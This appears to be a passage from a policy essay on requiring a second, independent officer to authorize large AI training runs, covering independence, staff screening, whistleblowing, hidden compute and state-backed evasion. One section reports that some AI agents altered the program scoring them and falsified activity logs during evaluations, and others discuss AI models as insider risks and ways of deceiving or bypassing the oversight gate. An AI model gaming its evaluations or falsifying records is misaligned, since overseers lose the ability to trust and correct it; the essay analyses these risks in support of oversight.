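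Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing a supervisor's independence by asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They would have all participating companies pay into a common fund run by an outside body. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the company's board and finally to the outside body, with a time limit at each step. They would begin with a contract, but they admit that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad, and they think lasting oversight needs a law.

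Formal independence doesn't ensure that anyone will say no. The Swiss financial regulator, for example, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A compliance officer would face similar pressure, since refusing a run could waste months of work by hundreds of people. Recording each approval and the reasons for it would help a superior notice an officer who never refuses.

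Under a domestic law, a regulator's officer seems the best choice of co-authorizer. The regulator could keep an examiner in each company who knows its systems and prepares the file, and choose the final signer from a pool shortly before the decision. This would make it harder for a company to win over the signer. It would also require more experts, though not many, since only the largest runs today reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

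A national officer offers little protection if the government wants the run. Under a treaty, the second signature would have to come from an international body or another party to the agreement. Governments that suspect one another of espionage would find this hard to accept, especially for military systems.

### Screening civilian staff

Some parts of the PRP would suit the compliance officer, the employees who request large runs, and the administrators who could disable the gate. An employer can check their identity and background, train them, test whether they can spot a false request, and require them to report any attempt to recruit them. It can also take them off the work temporarily while it looks into a concern. These measures don't need to cover other employees.

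The officers' finances matter for a different reason than a sergeant's debts do. An officer who owns shares in the developer, or hopes to work there, has a reason to approve its runs. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to serve fixed terms, declare their interests and observe a waiting period before joining the company.

Other parts of the PRP, such as the commander's access to health and credit records, would be unlawful or excessive in a private workplace. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally lets employers ask current staff medical questions only if they are job-related and necessary for the business, and the Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using lie detectors. European law gives health data special protection, and an employee's consent may not count as freely given when the employer asks for it. A legislature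 could create exceptions for a few sensitive posts, but it would need a stronger reason than Air Force practice. Letting superiors remove someone because they have lost confidence in them would be particularly dangerous, because a company could use that power against an officer who refused to authorize a run. A hearing before an outside panel, like the one the Energy Department offers, would suit civilians better.

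The evidence for intrusive screening is also weak. Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that many personnel security practices have limited evidence behind them. They add that most known insiders turned against their organizations after joining, so a check at hiring would have come too early. Monitoring how staff use the cluster is less intrusive than monitoring their health and more likely to reveal a covert run.

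### Could an AI system request or approve a run?

AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, so an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might well submit a training job. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that government agencies should treat the AI models they use for sensitive work as potential insiders. Like employees, these models have authorized access and could use it to leak information or sabotage systems. The proposal resembles a reliability program. Agencies would test each model under adversarial conditions before use, monitor it continuously, and withdraw its access if it showed signs they had defined in advance as disqualifying. Pistillo and colleagues caution that a model that behaves harmfully in controlled tests won't necessarily do so in real use. Their memorandum concerns government deployment and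 doesn't discuss who may start a training run.

An AI system could reasonably prepare and even submit a request, as long as a named person takes responsibility for it. The *Unified Policy Architecture* separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organization's authority to approve it, which also works for training runs. But the officer shouldn't accept the system's own records as proof of what it did. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's account that, during evaluations between May and July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents altered the program scoring them and falsified their activity logs. Engineers noticed unauthorized network traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Haas would have the same difficulty if she saw an odd pattern in a cluster's records that nobody could explain.

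An AI system should not give the second approval. If copies of one model both request and approve a run, almost anything that misleads one will mislead the other, so the second approval adds very little protection. Models from different companies would be more independent, but threats of dismissal or prison would not deter them. Martin and Mercer also warn that people may trust a system too much because it is nearly always right, and so miss a rare but very damaging falsehood.

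A model could still help the officer by checking the arithmetic or finding a change in thousands of lines of code. The rule could let it hold a suspicious job for human review but never release one. Its mistakes could then cause delays, which people can correct, but could not start an unapproved run. For the same reason, no AI agent should have access to the signing keys or administrator rights over the scheduler.

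### What laws and companies require now

None of the current laws or company commitments described here gives a second, independent person a veto over a training run.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours.

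A company could use the California law to bind itself by promising in its framework, which is legally enforceable, that no large run would start without a second person's approval. Breaking the promise could lead to a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Ortiz's chips would cost about $780 million at the price per chip that Scher and colleagues give, so the fine alone would hardly deter a determined company. The company could also rewrite the promise later.

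The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Companies that sign the code of practice under the act agree to keep their risk staff independent, protect their models against insiders, and normally bring in outside evaluators for new models. Kodama and Chen's summary includes no requirement for anyone to approve individual runs.

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the American advocacy group ARI says that three states have enacted laws requiring safety frameworks. It wants a federal law that requires an officer responsible for each company's framework and a team of government examiners modeled on those the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. Senior officials could halt dangerous development at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This would give the government power over training,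 but only to interrupt it in an emergency. ARI also claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, the government already has something like a veto over release, but only after training is finished.

The companies have made more progress on giving outsiders access. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave this access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove a few narrow categories of information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives the same account. Neither article mentions any power to stop a training run.

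Who pays an evaluator also matters. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. An evaluator with these ties might still report honestly, but it would be a poor choice to hold a veto.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could work covertly against their developers. Apollo can publish two reports, but it can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they give less access than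 OpenAI's chief executive had promised. These agreements also cover examination and publication, and the post describes no right to block training.

The existing practice most like a two-person rule comes from computer security. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access must give a coworker a business reason, and the coworker can then grant it for a limited time. Anthropic would apply this rule to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. The rule makes it harder for one person to commit theft or sabotage. But the coworker decides whether somebody may use a system, not whether a training run is legal, and both people work for the company that wants the run.

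*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites Air Force rules, in documents from 2013 and 2020, as possible inspiration for controlling who within a company can access powerful AI systems. It mentions them in a single sentence and doesn't apply them to the approval of training. Elsewhere it recommends security that would keep any employee from secretly running a large job to retrain a model, which is closer to co-authorization. It also proposes an independent board, but the board's main decision is whether the company may use a finished system internally.

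### Delay and leaked secrets

Waiting for approval need not be expensive, because Ortiz can apply a month in advance and use the chips for other jobs in the meantime. Most of the cost would come from late changes and wrong refusals. If Ortiz's $780 million worth of chips last four years, they lose about $530,000 in value each day. A week of idleness would therefore cost about $3.7 million, or 7 percent of what the chips lose over the whole 94-day run. A rule that covered every small experiment would be much more disruptive.

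The risk to secrets depends mainly on what the officer has to verify. The model's size and the amount of data reveal a good deal about a developer's methods, and even the METR researchers don't receive details of Anthropic's model architecture. An officer who repeats parts of the training also needs the model and the data, which makes her another insider who could steal them. Ansari describes a proposal to run such checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, which would reduce the risk but also give thieves another target.

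Haas may not need any of this to enforce a size limit. She can calculate from the number of chips, their peak speed and the running time that Ortiz's run can't exceed about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This upper bound is twice the declared figure, so it wouldn't settle a dispute close to the threshold, but it would expose a large violation without revealing how the model works. She could ask for the model's details only when she couldn't tell whether the run complied without them.

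For a few very large runs a year, this burden seems reasonable, because the rule would stop an employee acting alone and make it hard for anyone to claim that they passed the threshold by accident. The case for the rule is weaker if the officer must also judge the training methods. She would need to know much more, she would take longer and refuse legitimate work more often, and developers would have better reasons to keep her out.

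## Would a covert training run then need an accomplice?

The argument that it would has four premises:

1. Every large training run has to pass the gate, the point at which the cluster holds a job until the compliance officer signs.
2. Nobody can approve a run in the officer's place.
3. An officer who understood that a run was illegal would refuse it or report it.
4. Recruiting the officer is costly or risky.

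If every large run has to pass the gate and only Haas can open it, nobody can train a large model without her signature. If she would refuse any run she knew to be illegal, a violator has to win her over first, making her an accomplice. How hard she is to win over determines how many would-be violators give up.

Researchers have proposed parts of this arrangement, but apparently nobody has defended the whole argument. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four would require an authority's approval before training starts.

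The argument has a gap even if all four premises are true. An officer who didn't realize a run was illegal might sign for it, and the violator would then have a signature without an accomplice.

### Runs that never reach the gate

Haas sees only the jobs submitted to declared clusters, so anyone with an undeclared cluster can train a model without asking her. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research, and they are just as serious a problem for limits on training.

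Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. Co-authorization helps only with the first. They think that if the legal limit on training fell, governments could still monitor known facilities and track new chips, but hidden chips would become much harder to find.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The chips' locations are harder to establish. Epoch's catalog covers only large facilities, and the ones it lists house 15 percent of the total.

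Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but are much less useful for smaller ones. If a violator conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities equivalent to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be hard to hide. These estimates are rough, since the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study and intelligence agencies may be able to see more than outside researchers can.

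The importance of a hidden site depends on the legal limit on training compute. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need nearly eight months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but just over two days to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The stricter limit forbids more runs, but inspectors would have to find much smaller sites to enforce it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) offers a good reply, which is to track chips rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Few companies can make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips hidden before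 the agreement began. That stock couldn't grow, and it would gradually wear out and fall behind newer chips.

Inspections can help with what remains. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which may not refuse. But Scher notes that no member has ever done so, so nobody knows how well these inspections would work against a government that is hiding something.

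Co-authorization can't stop a hidden run, but it can make one more expensive. A company with 25,000 chips in a declared cluster can't use them for the illegal run, so it has to get other chips and house them at another site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, lists people who would have information about such a site, including builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers, and purchasing and legal staff. A hidden run may therefore need several accomplices, but the compliance officer isn't one of them. Some of the people listed could do their jobs without knowing what the site was for.

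A violator might instead run an unapproved job in a declared cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that checks a facility's electricity use for signs of training. It flagged even the modeled runs that were hardest to detect several times as often as it raised false alarms, so evidence would accumulate over a run that lasted weeks. Some lawful work can also trigger the detector, so an alarm is a good reason for a visit but not proof of a violation.

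### Other signatures and friendly officers

Haas will sometimes be ill or on holiday, so someone else must be able to sign for her. Each substitute gives a violator another person to ask for help. If three people can each approve a run alone, and each has a 5 percent chance of being willing to help, the chance that at least one is willing is 14 percent. An outside body can reduce this risk by naming one signer at a time and receiving a copy of every approval.

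Executives may not need a signature at all. As long as the gate exists only in software that their own administrators control, someone else can in practice approve in the officer's place.

An executive who appoints the officer can evade the rule even more easily, by giving the job to a loyal friend instead of approaching a stranger who might report him. The fourth premise, that recruiting the officer is risky, assumes that he has to approach a stranger. The remedy is for somebody else to employ and assign the officer. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own full-time inspectors at every American plant since 1978, as Scher mentions.

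Requiring more signatures from inside the company is a poor substitute. Scher considers a rule under which five or more employees from different divisions would regularly attest that no banned research was under way. He thinks it would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator. This is presumably because the employer can decide who signs or who knows enough to object, and employees who know nothing about the illegal project can sign honestly.

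### An officer who is deceived

If Ortiz convinces Haas that a forbidden run is permitted, he passes the gate without an accomplice. He has a good chance of convincing her if he knows which facts she checks and supplies them himself.

The defense is to make sure her facts come from several places. One method is the compute accounting described by Scher and Thiergart. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check samples of it, and the owner then has to show that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a violation. If Haas could account for 97 percent of the computation in Ortiz's cluster over the 94 days, the missing 3 percent would come to about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is far too little for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but three times the limit that Scher and colleagues want, so the accounting would be accurate enough to enforce a law with the higher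 limit but not one with theirs.

Checks like these can make an accomplice necessary again, though it would be someone other than the officer. If Haas gets the chip counts from the cluster's managers and the training records from its engineers, Ortiz can't deceive her unless some of them help or he deceives them as well. But if a single administrator controls every record she sees, that administrator can deceive her without an accomplice. Splitting control of the records is therefore as important as appointing the officer.

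Interviews can expose a deception that the staff haven't noticed. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately compare the company's declarations with what they know of their own work. An engineer who doesn't suspect anything illegal may still see that the declared model isn't the one she worked on. Interviews would not catch a project whose members had all agreed on a story, but they make it harder to hide one by keeping most of the staff ignorant.

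### Would the officer speak up?

The third premise assumes that an officer who recognizes an illegal run will act. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines people who did act, using a random sample of 30 well-known whistleblowing cases between 1978 and 2020, from fields as different as energy and intelligence. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87 percent seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and four received death threats.

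These cases can't show how likely an officer is to report a violation, because everyone in the sample reported one and became known for it. The sample is better evidence of the obstacles to reporting. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40 to 80 percent of the cases, even though these people all went ahead.

An officer has some advantages over these whistleblowers. Reporting is her job, she has an employer outside the company if the law is well designed, and she can stop a run by not signing. But anonymity may not protect her much, because if she is the only outsider who saw a request, the company will know who reported it. Sending every request to the regulator automatically would help, because she would no longer have to decide whether to make an accusation.

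She would also find out earlier than most whistleblowers do. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. Ortiz's run takes 94 days, so an engineer who agonized for six months before reporting it would be too late to stop the model from being trained. Haas would see the request before training began.

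Money could strengthen or weaken her resolve. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting fine, perhaps the 10 to 30 percent that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the reward would be at most $300,000 per violation. A company with $780 million worth of chips could offer far more for her silence. Percentage rewards are therefore a serious incentive only if the fines are large.

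Secret tests would make it riskier for the violator to recruit an accomplice. Scher proposes sting operations to catch researchers who would join a covert project and chip owners who would rent to one. Regulators could test officers in the same way. An officer who couldn't tell a real approach from a staged one would have a selfish reason to report every approach.

Scher also guesses that a ban, with penalties such as prison, would cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative. If it is roughly right, a violator would struggle to hire engineers as well as to win over the officer.

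### When a state gives the order

Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced state is the party most likely to cheat on an international agreement. Unlike Ortiz, a state can appoint the compliance officer, order her to sign, and make it a crime for her to tell anyone abroad. She would then be in much the same position as a launch crew that receives an authenticated order from the president.

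She would count as an accomplice under the agreement, but the term is misleading about how she became one. The premise that recruitment is risky is false in her case, because domestic law required her to obey and she could have gone to prison for refusing. Nobody had to work out what bribe she would accept or risk approaching her.

Leaders could publicly announce in advance that taking part in a secret project is a serious offense even if a superior orders it. Scher cites a precedent from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A reluctant officer could cite such an announcement to justify refusing. But leaders who decide to cheat can contradict it in private, and the officer would have to guess which instruction they would enforce.

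An officer from another country would be harder to command. A government that wanted to use its declared clusters for a covert run would have to deceive or recruit her, and her own government would have good reason to watch for both. Only with a foreign officer would co-authorization make a state need an accomplice it doesn't already control. The arrangement could still fail, because intelligence services routinely recruit foreign officials.

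Outsiders can also try to reach the state's own staff. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that a determined state might physically or digitally prevent employees from contacting inspectors. They suggest regular in-person interviews. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could control a building near the workplace, where the state would have to send relevant employees at intervals. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody could pick out an employee who had something to report. If the state stopped sending people, that would reveal a problem, and the agreement could treat the refusal as a violation. Whistleblowers and their families might also need asylum.

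These measures work best on people inspectors already know about. A secret project can keep its members off the list, and staff who believe in it may lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues concede that enough secrecy between teams, together with loyal staff, might defeat the interviews. Other countries would then have to rely on their intelligence agencies, which don't need permission from the state under inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned about violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own work.

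### What one more person adds

Most large covert runs would need accomplices even without a compliance officer, because many people work on each frontier model. Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work all rely on the difficulty of getting a large group to collude without a leak. Baker and colleagues call these methods personnel-based verification. They counted the "core contributors" listed in the developers' own papers for three models, and found 85 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 222 for Meta's Llama 3 and 712 for Google DeepMind's Gemini.

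Baker and colleagues caution that the developers define these categories differently and probably leave out many people who could report a violation, such as data center staff and suppliers. The GPT-4 list also excludes Microsoft, which provided the computing infrastructure. Counting all contributors, not only core ones, gives 287, 529 and 1,254. But these were lawful projects with no reason to stay small, so the lists don't show how few people could do similar work in secret, or how many of them would know it was illegal.

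To illustrate what the officer adds to such a group, suppose each of *N* insiders independently discloses the run with probability *p*. The chance that at least one does so is then 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The table uses invented values of *p*, 0.01 for ordinary insiders and 0.5 for the officer.

| Insiders who know | No officer | One more ordinary insider | One officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 5.9% | 52.5% |
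| 85 (GPT-4's core contributors) | 57.4% | 57.9% | 78.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 63.8% | 81.7% |
| 222 (Llama 3's) | 89.3% | 89.4% | 94.6% |
| 712 (Gemini's) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 100 insiders, adding the officer raises the chance of disclosure from about 63 to 82 percent. With five, adding her raises it from about 5 to 52 percent. One more ordinary employee would barely change either figure, and it would take 69 of them to match her effect. The number of people therefore matters less than whether one of them is much more likely to speak than the rest. If Haas were no braver or better protected than an average engineer, adding her would barely change the chance of disclosure.

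The 1 percent figure may be too high for people whom nobody questions or protects. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same expression for the chance of a leak in each unit of time. David Robert Grimes predicted in an earlier paper, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, that a secret among a few thousand people would come out within decades. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) amended the equations for groups whose size changes but kept the conclusions for groups of constant size.

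That prediction covers decades, but a covert training run might take only a year. If 3,000 people together have an even chance of keeping a secret for 30 years, each has about a 1 in 130,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. At that rate, 100 insiders would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a one-year run. An officer who had a 50 percent chance of disclosing the run would therefore account for nearly all the chance of exposure. Interviews and protected reporting should make the other insiders more likely to disclose, but nobody has measured by how much.

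### When everyone stays silent together

The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to stay silent. In a secret project, these decisions are probably linked, because the leaders choose people they trust, tell them all that the work is patriotic, and threaten them all with the same punishment. Each person may also leave the reporting to somebody else.

This can change the result greatly. Suppose that half of all covert projects silence everyone, while in the other half each insider discloses with probability 0.02. The average probability per insider is still 0.01, but the chance that at least one of 100 insiders discloses falls from 63 percent to 43 percent, and it cannot exceed 50 percent however many people the project employs.

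The officer's value then depends on whether the project can silence her too. If she still discloses with probability 0.5 in both kinds of project, she raises the chance that someone discloses from 43 to 72 percent. If the silent projects silence her as well, she raises it only to 50 percent, even if she is certain to disclose in the others, although her average disclosure rate is one half in both cases. An outside employer or a home in another country is useful because it makes her silence less dependent on everyone else's.

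The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, shows that a large workforce doesn't guarantee a leak. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and the FBI checked their backgrounds. If each had independently had a 1% chance of going to the newspapers, a leak would have been almost certain. Yet the public learned about the bomb only when the United States used it. Most of the workers didn't know what they were making, so there were far fewer real insiders than employees.

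The secret did reach the Soviet Union, through spies within the project. For anyone checking compliance with a treaty, a leak to a rival government is enough. But two of the most important spies, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, had approached Soviet intelligence themselves, and a government can't count on volunteers like them.

### Fewer people, more machines

All these calculations would change if AI systems replaced most of the researchers. In June 2026 Scher wrote that frontier companies were trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. Humans remained important, he wrote, but the balance would probably shift substantially toward AI within several years. He argues that most AI research now needs both experts and chips, but that a violator will need only the chips once AI systems can do the research themselves.

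Baker and colleagues agree that automation could weaken personnel-based verification, though they expect some people to remain as leaders, data center workers and perhaps overseers of the AI systems. There may be few such leaders. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that just a few company executives or government officials could end up controlling the most powerful AI capabilities.

A designated human becomes more valuable as the team shrinks, as long as she remains involved. In the table, the officer adds nothing noticeable to a project with 712 independent insiders, 18 percentage points to one with 100, and 48 points to one with five. If nobody else knew about the run, only she could report it.

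But a smaller team can also exclude the officer more easily. In a large company, an executive who wants to bypass the gate has to order several administrators to do it, any of whom might object. If AI agents run the cluster, he may only have to change their instructions. If a team of five could bypass the officer four times out of five without her finding out, her chance of disclosing the run would fall from 50 percent to 10 percent, and the total chance of disclosure from 52 percent to 14 percent. That is still almost three times the figure without her, but most of the increase she provided would be lost.

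The second effect will probably be stronger unless something other than people enforces the gate. As long as a cluster needs dozens of staff, their reluctance to break the law gives some protection to a rule in its software. If it needs only a handful, the protection has to come from the chips, from outside measurements of what the chips are doing, or from keys that the company can't obtain. Without any of these, the company could easily leave a human officer out of a run.

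The AI systems might themselves become informants. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse illegal work and try to report it. Somebody could remove that training, but that person would be another human who might talk. A change that stops one copy of a model from reporting will probably stop them all, so a thousand copies shouldn't be counted as a thousand insiders.

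Automation also makes hidden sites more worrying. Better algorithms reduce the computation a dangerous model requires, so a violator could use fewer chips as well as fewer people. Builders and suppliers who might have noticed a large secret data center would be less likely to notice a smaller one.

### Which threats the rule addresses

The rule works best against a lone employee. In a declared cluster, Ortiz can't start a large run without Haas, and if her facts come from several independent people, he can't easily fool her alone, so he would need an accomplice. The rule also catches honest mistakes by an engineer who misjudges a run's size or is in no state to notice it.

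Employees who plan a covert training run as a group already have accomplices. The rule forces them to also recruit or deceive an outside officer, or to include people who can disable the gate. This is a real obstacle if they can't choose the officer and she owes them nothing, but a weak one if she has worked beside them for years and hopes the company will hire her next.

The rule is useful against a company's leaders only if they don't employ the officer, they can't switch off the gate, and outside inspectors know where the company's chips are. Without those conditions, the chief executive needs subordinates who will follow orders, and he already had them before Haas was appointed.

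Requiring a second signature helps least against a secret project with government backing, which is what Scher and colleagues most want to prevent. An officer who answers to that government adds almost no protection. A foreign officer could keep an illegal project out of the declared clusters, but the project might continue in undeclared ones, where the chances of finding it depend on chip tracking, inspections and intelligence.
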